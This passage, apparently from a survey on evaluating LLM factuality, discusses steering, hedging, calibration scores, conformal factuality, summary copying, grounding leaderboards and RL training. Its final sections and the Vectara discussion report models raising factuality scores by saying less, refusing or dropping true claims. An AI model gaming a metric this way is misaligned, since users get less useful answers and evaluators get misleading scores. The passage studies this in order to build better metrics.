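| Model | Truthful | Informative | Product | Both (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
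| LLaMA | 31.6% → 49.1% | 97% → 89% | 30.5% → 43.5% | 28% → 38% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% | 32.5% → 65.1% | 32% → 64% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% | 51.5% → 74.0% | 48% → 72% |

Informative answers make up almost all of Alpaca's gain, about 70% of Vicuna's, and about 55% of LLaMA's. Non-answers therefore explain less than half of ITI's effect on Vicuna and LLaMA. As Li and colleagues increased the intervention strength *α*, LLaMA replied "I have no comment" more often. They suggest that users choose *α* according to how much they mind untruthful replies.

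A multiple-choice test removes the option of not answering. On TruthfulQA's own multiple-choice version, ITI helped much less, raising accuracy from 25.7% to 25.9% for LLaMA and from 33.3% to 38.9% for Vicuna. Steering seems to have changed what the models volunteered more than which answer they found most probable. (The benchmark's creators have since revised it and now recommend a version with two choices per question, according to *DISCO* (2025).)

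ITI did carry over to other questions, however. Li and colleagues applied the directions learned from TruthfulQA to multiple-choice versions of two trivia sets, and LLaMA's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) repeated this with LLaMA2-7B-Chat and found gains of 7.0 and 5.3 points on a score based on the probability the model gives to true answers. Because the model only has to rank the true answer above the listed false ones, these gains can't come from saying less, but they also don't show that it would write the true answer on its own.

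#### Later tests of steering

*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) tested ITI again on LLaMA2-7B-Chat's open-ended TruthfulQA answers, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. Truthfulness rose only from 56.4% to 57.6%, and informativeness from 25.6% to 27.8%. The gain is far smaller than in 2023, but so much else changed that it is hard to say why. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing a reference answer, and it rated even the unmodified model's answers as mostly uninformative.

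In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) returned to Alpaca to test whether ITI's choice of heads matters. With ITI's own directions, 16 selected heads clearly beat random sets of 16. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible change at each set of heads. With these trained changes, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both lost much less informativeness than ITI did at the same level of truthfulness. ITI's losses were therefore avoidable on this test. However, the changes were also trained on TruthfulQA, so they may partly reflect the skeptical tone that its questions reward.

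Newer steering methods also differ in how informative they keep the answers. On Llama-3-8B, *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) reports that its method raised the product score by about 17% and kept informativeness above 96%. An older method, ActAdd, raised the product score by 13% but made the answers noticeably less informative.

Truthfulness can also fall when a model improves. DoLa is a decoding rule that favors words whose probability grows between a model's earlier and final layers. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives its results on LLaMA-33B:

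| | Truthful | Informative | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without DoLa | 62.5% | 69.0% | 31.7% |
| With DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 49.1% |

The model made more false statements with DoLa because it gave informative answers to many more questions. Of those answers, 53% were truthful, compared with 46% without DoLa. If the model had only become more willing to answer, its accuracy would not normally have risen too.

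Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters each question six times, then steered them toward "unknown". They call a wrong answer uncertain if at most two of five further samples repeated it, and confident if at least four did. Steering raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on uncertain errors, 2 to 5 points on confident errors and 1 to 7 points on correct answers. Even where one of the other samples had been right, steering corrected only 3% to 11% of the errors, while steering in a random direction corrected 6% to 9%. The method makes models abstain more, mainly on uncertain errors, but adds almost nothing to their ability to answer correctly.

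Making a model abstain by changing an internal feature may not reveal how the model normally decides whether to answer. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) studied a feature of Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar names. Raising the feature made the model abstain, but only at values well beyond those ordinary questions produce.

### How graders treat "may" and "I think"

Suppose a bridge opened in 1932 and an answer says it "may have opened in 1934". A grader could ignore the hedge and mark the claim false, leave the claim out because it isn't definite, or accept it because someone might reasonably have thought so. The table applies these rules to the baseline from the worked example, which has 12 true claims and 8 false ones.

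| Grading rule | Precision, no hedges | Five false claims hedged | All claims hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore hedges | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Leave out hedged claims | 60% | 80% | No claims left |
| Accept any hedged claim | 60% | 85% | 100% |

SimpleQA marks an answer wrong if it contradicts the reference answer, even if it is hedged. For long answers, the score for a hedged claim depends on whether the model that extracts the claims keeps the word "may", and on how the checking model interprets it. Studies that compare a model that hedges with one that doesn't should state how they scored hedged claims.

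TruthfulQA's human graders give a false answer 0 for truth, a false answer with "I'm not sure" 0.2, a true answer with the same hedge 0.8, and a true answer without the hedge 1. Hedging therefore raises the expected truth score whenever the answer is less than 50% likely to be right. The headline results remove this incentive by counting every score of at least 0.5 as true and the rest as false, so a hedge doesn't change whether an answer counts as true. Vague answers are penalized on informativeness instead. For example, "Voodoo dolls have many uses" gets an informativeness score of 0.2.

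Automatic judges are less predictable. Lin and colleagues found that their judge model tended to misgrade qualified answers. For example, it marked as false a correct reply that the effect of swallowing powdered glass depends on particle size. The judge in *REAL* (2025) is instructed to count speculative claims as untruthful when the answer presents them as fact, so the same speculation could pass with "possibly" in front. Under the same instructions, a bare "I have no comment" is uninformative, but the judge may credit an answer that explains why the matter is uncertain and what evidence would settle it.

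Ignoring hedges when scoring claims is the hardest rule to game, but it gives a model no credit for hedges that mark its weakest claims. A score that rewards useful hedges has to compare the stated confidence with how often the claims are right.

### Honest hedging and the Brier score

The Brier score does this for confidence stated as a number. If a model states probability *p* for a claim, and *o* is 1 when the claim is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score is the average of (*p* − *o*)². Lower is better, and a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to the claim.

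Now group the claims by stated confidence. Let group *k* contain a share *w*ₖ of the claims, with stated confidence *p*ₖ and a share *a*ₖ that are right, and let *a* be the share right overall. The score then splits into three parts:

Brier = Σ*w*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *a*ₖ)² − Σ*w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

- **Reliability**, the first sum, measures miscalibration and is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.
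- **Resolution**, the second sum, measures how far the stated confidence separates claims that are likely to be right from claims that aren't. More is better, so the formula subtracts it.
- **Uncertainty**, the last part, depends only on how often the model is right.

The next table compares four ways a model that is right 60% of the time could state its confidence. In the last two rows, the model divides its claims into two halves, one 90% accurate and the other 30% accurate.

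| Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 95% | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.3625 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% on one half, 60% on the other | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 90% on one half, 30% on the other | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The second row shows blanket hedging, with the same calibrated but uninformative model as in the discussion of selective prediction. The model in the third row is overconfident throughout but more useful than the one in the second, because the reader knows which half of its answers to doubt. **Lower calibration error alone therefore can't show that a model has become better at recognizing its mistakes.** A developer could eliminate the calibration error in the first row by teaching the model to attach "60%" to every answer.

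Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found this conflict in practice in *The ACUTE Protocol*. They compared probes, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' tests, with standard ways of adjusting the model's own probabilities. They also scored the resulting decisions to trust or reject an output, averaging over low and high stakes, with 1 as a perfect score. In a test of six models calling software tools, the best-calibrated adjustment had a calibration error of 0.02 and a decision score of 0.78. A probe of the models' later layers had a higher calibration error, 0.07, but a better decision score, 0.87.

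A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence gets a perfect Brier score of 0, so evaluations still have to report accuracy alongside the score.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, looks instead at how a model spreads its probability over the options in a multiple-choice question, including "I don't know". Two models both give the right option 40%. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Accuracy can't separate them. Burns' score is

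(probability on the right answer − probability on wrong answers) × (1 − probability on "I don't know")

which gives −0.19 and +0.12. In tests of six models on 12 adapted benchmarks, every model scored below zero on half of the benchmarks.

The score captures a real difference, but unlike the Brier score, it doesn't reward honest confidence. If a model believes that one of two answers is 60% likely to be right, its expected score is 0.04 when it reports 60% and 40%, and 0.20 when it assigns 100% to the likelier answer.

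### Answers at a coarser level of detail

A model can lower its risk of error by being vague, without using any hedge words. A model unsure of a date can usually give the right decade, but a test that accepts only the exact date gives it no credit. A test that accepts any true answer is too lenient, since "in the 20th century" would nearly always pass.

*Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) proposes a setup called GRANOLA, which lists correct answers to each question at several levels of detail. An answer is accurate if it matches any of them, and a separate informativeness score gives more credit for a more detailed match. The table uses made-up probabilities and credits to show how such credit could work for a model unsure when a bridge opened.

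| Answer | Chance of being right | Credit if right | Expected credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 1932 | 30% | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1932 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| The 1930s | 85% | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| The 20th century | 99% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The model does best with the last answer if only accuracy counts, with the first if the test requires the full date, and with the year if the test gives graded credit.

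Yona and colleagues also tested DRAG, a method for choosing an answer's level of detail. The model answers the same question several times, and DRAG combines the replies into a less specific answer that fits them. If the replies name different towns in one province, for example, the combined answer might be the province. Accuracy across all levels rose by nearly 20 points on average compared with ordinary decoding. The gain shows that the model often had correct information that was less specific than its usual answer. The method adds no new knowledge, because the combined answers come from the same model.

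Experimenters should also compare answers at the same level of specificity. If a new version answers with decades instead of years and is right 85% of the time, the experimenter should convert the old version's years to decades before comparing the two. If the old version then also reaches 85%, the new one has only become less specific.

### Conformal factuality

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, turn this kind of retreat into a procedure with a guaranteed error rate. The user chooses a rate *α*, such as 20%, and the procedure makes answers less specific until at most that share of them should contain an error. In principle, it can weaken claims or remove them. The main version removes them:

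1. Collect *n* answers to questions like those the system will face, split them into claims, and check every claim.
2. Give each claim a confidence score, for instance by counting how often it recurs when the model answers the same question again.
3. For each answer, find its safe threshold, the lowest cutoff that would remove all of its false claims.
4. Sort the *n* safe thresholds from lowest to highest, and pick the one in position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
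5. In each new answer, delete every claim that scores below this threshold, and join the rest into a text.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its safe threshold is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 positions when ranked with theirs. The chance that it is no higher than the one in position *k* is therefore at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − *α*. When it is no higher, the procedure removes every false claim.

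Suppose nine checked answers have safe thresholds of 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 9. A new answer has ten claims, with confidence scores of 10, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 2 and 1.

| Chance of an error-free answer | Position *k* | Threshold | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 60% | 6 | 3 | 8 of 10 |
| At least 80% | 8 | 6 | 6 of 10 |
| At least 90% | 9 | 9 | 3 of 10 |

Raising the guarantee from 80% to 90% removes half of the remaining claims. A 95% guarantee would require at least 19 checked answers, and with only nine, the procedure would have to delete every claim. Mohri and Hashimoto report guarantees of 80% to 90% on biographies, short factual questions and math problems while keeping most of the original output.

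The guarantee covers whole answers, which makes it stricter than it may sound. If errors were independent, each claim in a ten-claim answer would need about a 98% chance of being right for the whole answer to have an 80% chance of being error-free. But an empty answer also counts as error-free, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that an answer is useful, as Huang also notes. The guarantee also holds only on average. If three quarters of the questions were about famous people and the rest about obscure ones, a system could meet an 80% target with error-free answers to 90% of the first group and 50% of the second.

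The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are poor. With random scores, some false claims would score very high, so the threshold would rise until hardly any claims were left. The error rate therefore doesn't show how well the scores separate true claims from false ones, but the amount of content kept does. To compare two confidence scores, an experimenter can set the same *α* for both and see which keeps more true claims. This matched comparison fixes the error rate instead of the amount said.

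### Do hedges match a model's uncertainty?

A prompt can usually make a model hedge, so the harder question is whether it hedges in the right places. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona et al., 2024) compares how decisively a model words a claim with how consistently it makes that claim when asked again. A model is too decisive if it states a date flatly but gives other dates in most of its repeated answers, and too cautious if it says "possibly" about a date it always repeats. The models tested did poorly on this measure.

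In a broader comparison, *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) again found that models largely failed to match their wording to their own uncertainty. Ordinary prompts for expressing uncertainty helped only slightly, and some methods for matching confidence to factual accuracy made the wording a worse guide to the model's uncertainty. Prompts that asked the model to reflect on its confidence worked much better, improving the match between wording and uncertainty by up to 61%.

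Even a perfect match would leave many errors without a warning, because models often repeat the same mistake. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests, two of the three models made more confident errors than uncertain ones (259 versus 180 for LLaMA 3.1 8B, and 576 versus 328 for Gemma 3 12B). Hedges based on repeated answers would miss most of those confident errors. A study of hedging therefore needs to measure how consistently a model repeats its answers and also use the Brier score to check its confidence against whether those answers are correct.

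Hedges also have to change what readers do. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers themselves. They seemed to improve because they relied less on its wrong answers, although they still relied on some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Two models could therefore place their hedges equally well but differ in how much they help readers, solely because of the wording.

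## Summaries and answers based on a given source

When a user supplies a document, the model can take facts from it instead of relying on its training. A summary or answer is faithful if every claim in it follows from the source, whether or not the source is right. A model can still improve its score by saying less, and it can also do so by copying from the source.

Suppose a newspaper reports: "The council approved the bridge on 4 May after a six-hour debate. It will cost £12 million, twice the first estimate." A model could copy the first sentence, write that the council discussed a bridge, or decline to summarize. All three responses avoid errors, but they omit the doubled cost. "Council backs bridge despite doubled cost" is a better summary, but the model has to combine two sentences to write it and could make a mistake in doing so.

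### Copying and faithfulness

*FEQA* (2020), which introduced a method for checking summaries, observed that factual errors became more frequent as summaries copied less. A new summarizer could therefore seem more faithful than an old one just because it copies more. In *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021), Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues tested how much of the published progress remains when systems copy the same amount. Lee's test of image captions made a similar comparison, but matched systems on how many objects they named.

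The paper's main measure is copied share (called "coverage" in the paper), the percentage of a summary's words that come from the article. "The council backed the bridge after a long debate" takes seven of its nine words from the newspaper's first sentence, so its copied share is 78%. A second measure, density, is the average length of the copied stretches, and is highest for summaries that copy whole sentences.

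Copying does not guarantee faithfulness. If an article reports that a company denied it had lost money, the summary "it had lost money" has a copied share of 100% and is unfaithful. But copying usually helps, so Ladhak and colleagues built a control for each level of it:

1. Calculate the copied share of every human-written summary in the training data, and sort the examples into four groups from least to most copying.
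2. Train a separate copy of BART, a small summarization model with 406 million parameters, on each group. Train a baseline on all the data.
3. Have three people judge whether each of 200 summaries from each model is faithful. The model's score is the share of "faithful" judgments.
4. Draw a trade-off curve through the four controls, and compare any other method with the curve at that method's own copied share.

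They did this for two kinds of text. In Gigaword, the model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news story, and in Wikihow, it condenses a paragraph of instructions into a sentence. The table gives the Gigaword results, with the values in the last column estimated by drawing a straight line between the two nearest controls.

| System | Copied share | Faithful | Control at the same copied share |
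|---|---|---|---|
| Control 1 (least copying) | 50.3% | 71.8% | |
| Control 2 | 60.6% | 79.5% | |
| Control 3 | 73.6% | 86.7% | |
| Control 4 (most copying) | 86.9% | 89.2% | |
| Baseline | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation and DAE are the published methods tested. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that are hardest for the model to predict. DAE checks the grammatical links between words in each training summary against the article, and trains the model only on the words that pass. They beat the baseline by 3.8 and 3.0 points respectively, but neither beat the control. On Wikihow, Loss Truncation again fell below the curve, while DAE was slightly above it.

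Ladhak and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from copying more, but the Gigaword figures support a weaker conclusion. Loss Truncation gained 3.8 points over the baseline, while the control curve rises by only about 0.6 points between the two models' copied shares. Most of the gain came from catching up with the curve, which the baseline was well below. Extra copying may therefore explain little of the gain, but the methods still did no better than ordinary training on a suitable quarter of the data. With 200 articles, differences of about a point could be chance.

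On Wikihow, the human-written summaries average 5.5 words in the group with the most copying and 7.6 in the group with the least. The controls that copy more probably also write less, so the Wikihow curve mixes two ways of avoiding errors, copying and writing less. On Gigaword, the summaries average about eight words in every group.

The selector in the last row is Ladhak and colleagues' own method. It takes one summary from each of the four controls, estimates which are faithful, and, among those, picks the one that copies least. Its headlines copied 11.5 points less than the baseline's and were about as faithful. When human judgments replaced the estimates, the chosen headlines were 98% faithful with a copied share of 63.6%, so at least one of the four candidates was nearly always faithful, and the hard part was recognizing it. The selector had the advantage of learning from human judgments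 of these models' summaries, which Loss Truncation and DAE did not.

Ladhak and colleagues mention that Dreyer and colleagues independently argued, also in 2021, for taking copying into account. The two prominent leaderboards described next guard against empty answers, but their scores don't adjust for copying, so a model could do well on either by quoting the right passages.

### FACTS Grounding

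*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from Google with 1,719 human-written requests. Each request comes with a document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to use only that document. Each of three judge models marks a response accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The score is the share of responses marked accurate, averaged over the judges.

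A short, evasive response could easily pass this check. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell, and the response is "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The judges therefore also decide whether each response addresses the request. If all three say it doesn't, the response counts as inaccurate.

| Model | Score before disqualification | Score after |
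|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% |
| o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% |

Disqualification moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second, although the gap between first and second place was smaller than the margins of error (just under two points either way) both before and after. Disqualification also cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead over GPT-4o from 2.4 points to 0.6.

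The rule is lenient because it disqualifies a response only when all three judges agree. Jacovi and colleagues tested the judges on 450 responses that already had correct labels, and the results suggest that each judge alone missed between 63% and 81% of the inadequate ones. The rule would therefore have missed at least 81% of them, and a response that covers half of what the user wanted will probably not be disqualified. Jacovi and colleagues chose unanimity to keep the benchmark focused on grounding while removing the worst responses.

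*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the rule in a second version with better judges, and added tests of memory, web search and questions about images. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score (74.2%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%).

Models that knew more were not necessarily better at using a document. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of the memory questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 63.2%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher on grounding. The contrast is sharper between o3, which scored 57.1% on memory and 36.2% on grounding, and GPT-5 mini, which scored 16.0% and 58.3%. o3's low grounding score may come from adding outside knowledge or from writing longer answers. One unsupported claim fails the whole response, so the grounding score penalizes length, as the per-caption rate for images does.

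The image questions have a stricter safeguard against models saying less. People listed the essential facts for each question, and a response counts as accurate only if it includes enough of these facts and contradicts nothing.

| Model | No contradiction | Includes essential facts | Accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64.7% | 59.9% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.8% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

GPT-5 leads by 5.9 points if we count only contradictions, but trails by 2.8 points if answers must also be reasonably complete. The accuracy figures have margins of error of about 3.5 points, so the final order is uncertain, but GPT-5 no longer leads. Cheng and colleagues describe the Gemini models as more recall-oriented and the GPT models as more precision-oriented.

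### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, has ranked models by how faithfully they summarize since 2023. In late 2025 it introduced a harder version, with more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport. Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage and to keep the summary within 20% of the passage's length. If the text is unreadable or insufficient, the model should reply with a fixed sentence saying it can't summarize the text. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

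The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail, not counting articles the model declined to summarize. Vectara found higher rates on long and complex articles, so a model could improve its rate by refusing those. The leaderboard therefore shows the answer rate (the share of articles summarized) and the average summary length.

Suppose model A summarizes 90% of the articles with a hallucination rate of 3%, and model B summarizes all of them with a rate of 5%. A ranks first on hallucination rate, but it produces a faithful summary for only 87% of the articles (0.90 × 0.97), compared with 95% for B. Unless the articles that A declined to summarize were unusable, most users would be better off with B.

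Vectara's chart of the 25 best models included only those with an answer rate of at least 95%. At launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite led with a hallucination rate of 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6% and did not make the chart. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 also had rates above 10%.

The cutoff limits the effect of refusals but doesn't remove it. If a model with a 3.3% hallucination rate answered for exactly 95% of the articles and would have hallucinated on every article it declined, its rate over all articles would be 8.1%. Refusals within the permitted 5% could therefore change the ranking of models whose rates are a few points apart, but they can't explain the gap between Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro.

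Length could explain more of the gap, because the prompt sets a maximum length but no minimum. Under the 1 − *p*ⁿ formula used earlier for captions, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would need about 4.4 times as many claims as Flash-Lite's for length to explain the whole gap. That seems unlikely, but making a summary 50% longer could raise a 5% rate to 7.4%. Readers can roughly check for this by comparing the average summary lengths.

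### Changing or removing the evidence

Even a complete and accurate answer may not depend on the source. For example, a model might give the opening date of a famous bridge from its training data rather than from the document provided. An experimenter can test for this by editing the document and asking the same question again.

| Document | Answer from a model that uses it |
|---|---|
| Original, with an opening date of 1932 | 1932 |
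| Date changed to 1937 | 1937 |
| Sentence with the date removed | The document doesn't give a date |
| An unrelated sentence changed | 1932 |

A model that answers from memory would give 1932 every time. It would have perfect precision and recall on the original document, because those scores compare its answer with the truth, not with what it would have answered given different evidence.

A model can pass a question that asks only for a date by copying whatever year it finds in the source. A better question requires the model to infer the answer from the text. If the source says a bridge opened in 1932 and closed in 1970, the experimenter can ask how long it was open. Changing the opening date to 1937 should change the answer from 38 years to 33, and the model can't copy either number because neither appears in the text.

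#### Pairs of images

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) applies this idea to pictures. Each test item consists of two computer-drawn versions of one scene that differ in one fact relevant to the answer. In the main task, the model must give the coordinates of a named point. It gets credit only if it answers correctly for both versions, so a model that gives the same answer to both always fails.

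Before the training that the paper studies, a model with 3 billion parameters got 45.5% of 600 pairs right and one with 7 billion got 76.8% right. With the images removed, every response was the same and the score was zero. When a 72-billion-parameter model received captions written without knowledge of the question instead of the images, it got at most 5.4% of pairs right, so the task depends on details that a general caption tends to leave out.

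A model can't raise this score by declining to answer or being vague, since either one fails the pair. But a failed pair doesn't necessarily mean the model ignored the picture. If errors on the two versions were independent, getting 76.8% of pairs right would correspond to getting about 88% of single images right, and many of the failures could be misreadings. The task also has many possible answers, so guessing is less likely to succeed than on yes/no questions, where a model that guessed at random each time would get 25% of pairs right without looking.

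#### Swapped objects

In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), experimenters replace an object in a picture with a different one, then ask the model whether the original object is there. The right answer is always no, but LLaVA-1.5-7B answered yes 63% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 50% and Qwen3-VL-32B 35%. The much smaller Qwen3-VL-4B had the lowest rate, 27%.

These figures are harder to interpret than the paired scores because a model that always answered no would have a perfect rate of zero. Part of the difference between the models may reflect how readily they answer yes. Scoring the original and altered pictures together would remove the advantage of always answering no.

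The same study let models answer "unknown". With no image, none of the five models tested chose it in any measurable share of cases. But two of them usually chose it when heavy noise covered the image, Gemma-3-12B 78% of the time and Qwen3-VL-32B 81%. The other three chose it at most 3% of the time under the same noise.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) uses the term "mirage" for an answer that appears to describe an image the model never received. *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025) gives an example in which a model received only a black image and explained that "The image shows two individuals wearing basketball jerseys". The statement it had to check was about basketball players, so the jerseys probably came from that text. Written explanations like this are poor evidence that a model used the image.

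#### Blank images and random variation

Removing the image also shows how much of a test models can answer from the text alone. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish-language benchmark, scores models once without the images and once without the questions, since models can sometimes find the right choice from the answer options alone.

A changed answer does not always mean that the model used the evidence, because many models vary their answers from one run to the next. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) first measures this variation by counting how often a model chooses a different action when it sees the identical frame of the road again. The table compares this rate with the rates for two kinds of altered input, for three of the models tested on 144 frames.

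| Model | Choice changes: same frame | Blank frame | Frame from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 1.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 79.2% | 77.1% | 79.2% |

Kimi K3 changed its choice on 77% of blank frames, but it changed just as often when nothing was different, so the 77% is not strong evidence that it used the image. MiniCPM changed its choice on every blank frame, the best possible result, but almost never when it was shown a different road. Its choices clearly depended on whether it had a picture, but it is much less clear whether they depended on what was in the picture. The same action may have been right for many of the scenes, which could explain why its choice rarely changed.

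Qwen failed a further test with mirrored frames, although its other results seem the most convincing of the three. A model that steers left for one picture should steer right for the mirror image, but Qwen never switched direction in 50 cases where it had chosen one. Experimenters should therefore decide in advance what the new answer ought to be, and not only count how often the answer changes.

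Blanking an image and removing it can also give opposite results. For SmolVLM, a small model, the action stayed the same on 90% of frames when a grey rectangle replaced the road, but changed on 90% when the image was removed. Based on removal alone, the model would have seemed to depend heavily on the image's content.

Small samples also make real differences harder to identify. In *GroundBench* (2026), which tests whether models can locate the usable parts of objects, one model succeeded in 16 of 19 cases in one condition with the image, but only 9 of 19 without it. The text alone contained enough information to answer, so the drop suggests that the image still influenced the model. But the experiment had only one response per prompt, and the paper concludes that it can't distinguish use of the image from random variation.

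### When the source contradicts what the model knows

Editing a well-known fact makes the document conflict with the model's memory. If the document now gives 1937 for a famous bridge and the model still answers 1932, the model may have ignored the document, or it may have read it, noticed the mistake and given the true date. The test counts both cases as failures, although in the second the model used the document and served the user well.

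The right answer depends on the instruction. Jacovi and colleagues require models to keep to the document even where it conflicts with outside knowledge. A lawyer who wants to know what a contract contains needs this. But someone who asks when a bridge opened probably wants the true date, and the most useful answer might be "The document gives 1937, but the bridge opened in 1932." Under the FACTS Grounding rule, that whole response should fail because the document doesn't support its second half. The same change in behavior can therefore make a model's answers more faithful to the source but less accurate.

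Experimenters can avoid much of the conflict by editing facts that the model can't know, such as the details of an invented company. The computer-drawn scenes in *Same Reward, Different Skills* have this advantage because the model can't have memorized their coordinates. With real documents, it helps to ask each question without the document first. If the model answers correctly from memory, a correct answer with the document is only weak evidence that it used the document, and an answer that doesn't follow the edit is ambiguous. Questions that the model gets wrong from memory are more informative, because a correct answer given with the document most likely came from it.

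## What training for factuality changes

Most recent attempts to make models more truthful use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. The studies below mostly use a version called GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for all the answers to that question. Many also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output moves away from what the starting model would have written. When the reward is a factuality score, training can teach any habit that raises the score, including saying less.

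### Why rewarding precision favors short answers

Suppose a model could make six claims about a person, which have a 98%, 95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 40% chance of being right. The table shows its expected score if it makes only the claims most likely to be right and errors are independent.

| Claims made | Reward: precision | Reward: 1 if every claim is right, otherwise 0 | True claims expected |
|---|---|---|---|
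| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 4.6 |

Both rewards are highest for an answer with a single claim, so a model gains by dropping even the claim that is 95% likely to be right. Precision does fall slightly when the model drops a true claim from an answer that also contains errors. In the worked example, this lowers the baseline's precision from 60% to 58%, while dropping a false claim raises it to 63%. The all-or-nothing reward never falls when the model drops a claim, true or false.

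In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small open models with the all-or-nothing reward and no KL penalty. They subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward for answers with little detail, but this was too weak to prevent short answers. The number of true claims in the table is calculated from the published claim counts and precision.

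| Model and test | Answers with no false claim | Claims per answer | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B, FACTS Grounding | 35.0% → 79.4% | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 |
| MiMo-7B, FActScore | 1.0% → 10.0% | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 |
| MiMo-7B, LongFact | 32.0% → 51.5% | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, FActScore | 5.0% → 44.2% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 |
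| Qwen3-4B, LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 |

On FACTS Grounding, MiMo-7B's share of error-free answers more than doubled, but its answers lost over half of their true content. Answers contained fewer true claims in five of the six rows, and in all six with a training variant that ignored the model's reasoning. The first column counts a refusal as error-free, and the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30% of the FActScore prompts.

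Wang and colleagues tried two stronger remedies. One gave a bonus when a judge model rated the new answer more informative than the original model's answer. This hardly raised the number of claims, perhaps because the judge scored down the longer originals for their errors. The other rewarded the model according to how many claims it made compared with the original. Answers grew longer, but this variant had the lowest accuracy on all three tests. *Beyond Monolithic Rewards* (2025) found the same drift toward short answers in models that read images. It penalized wrong answers that were shorter than the shortest right answer in their group.

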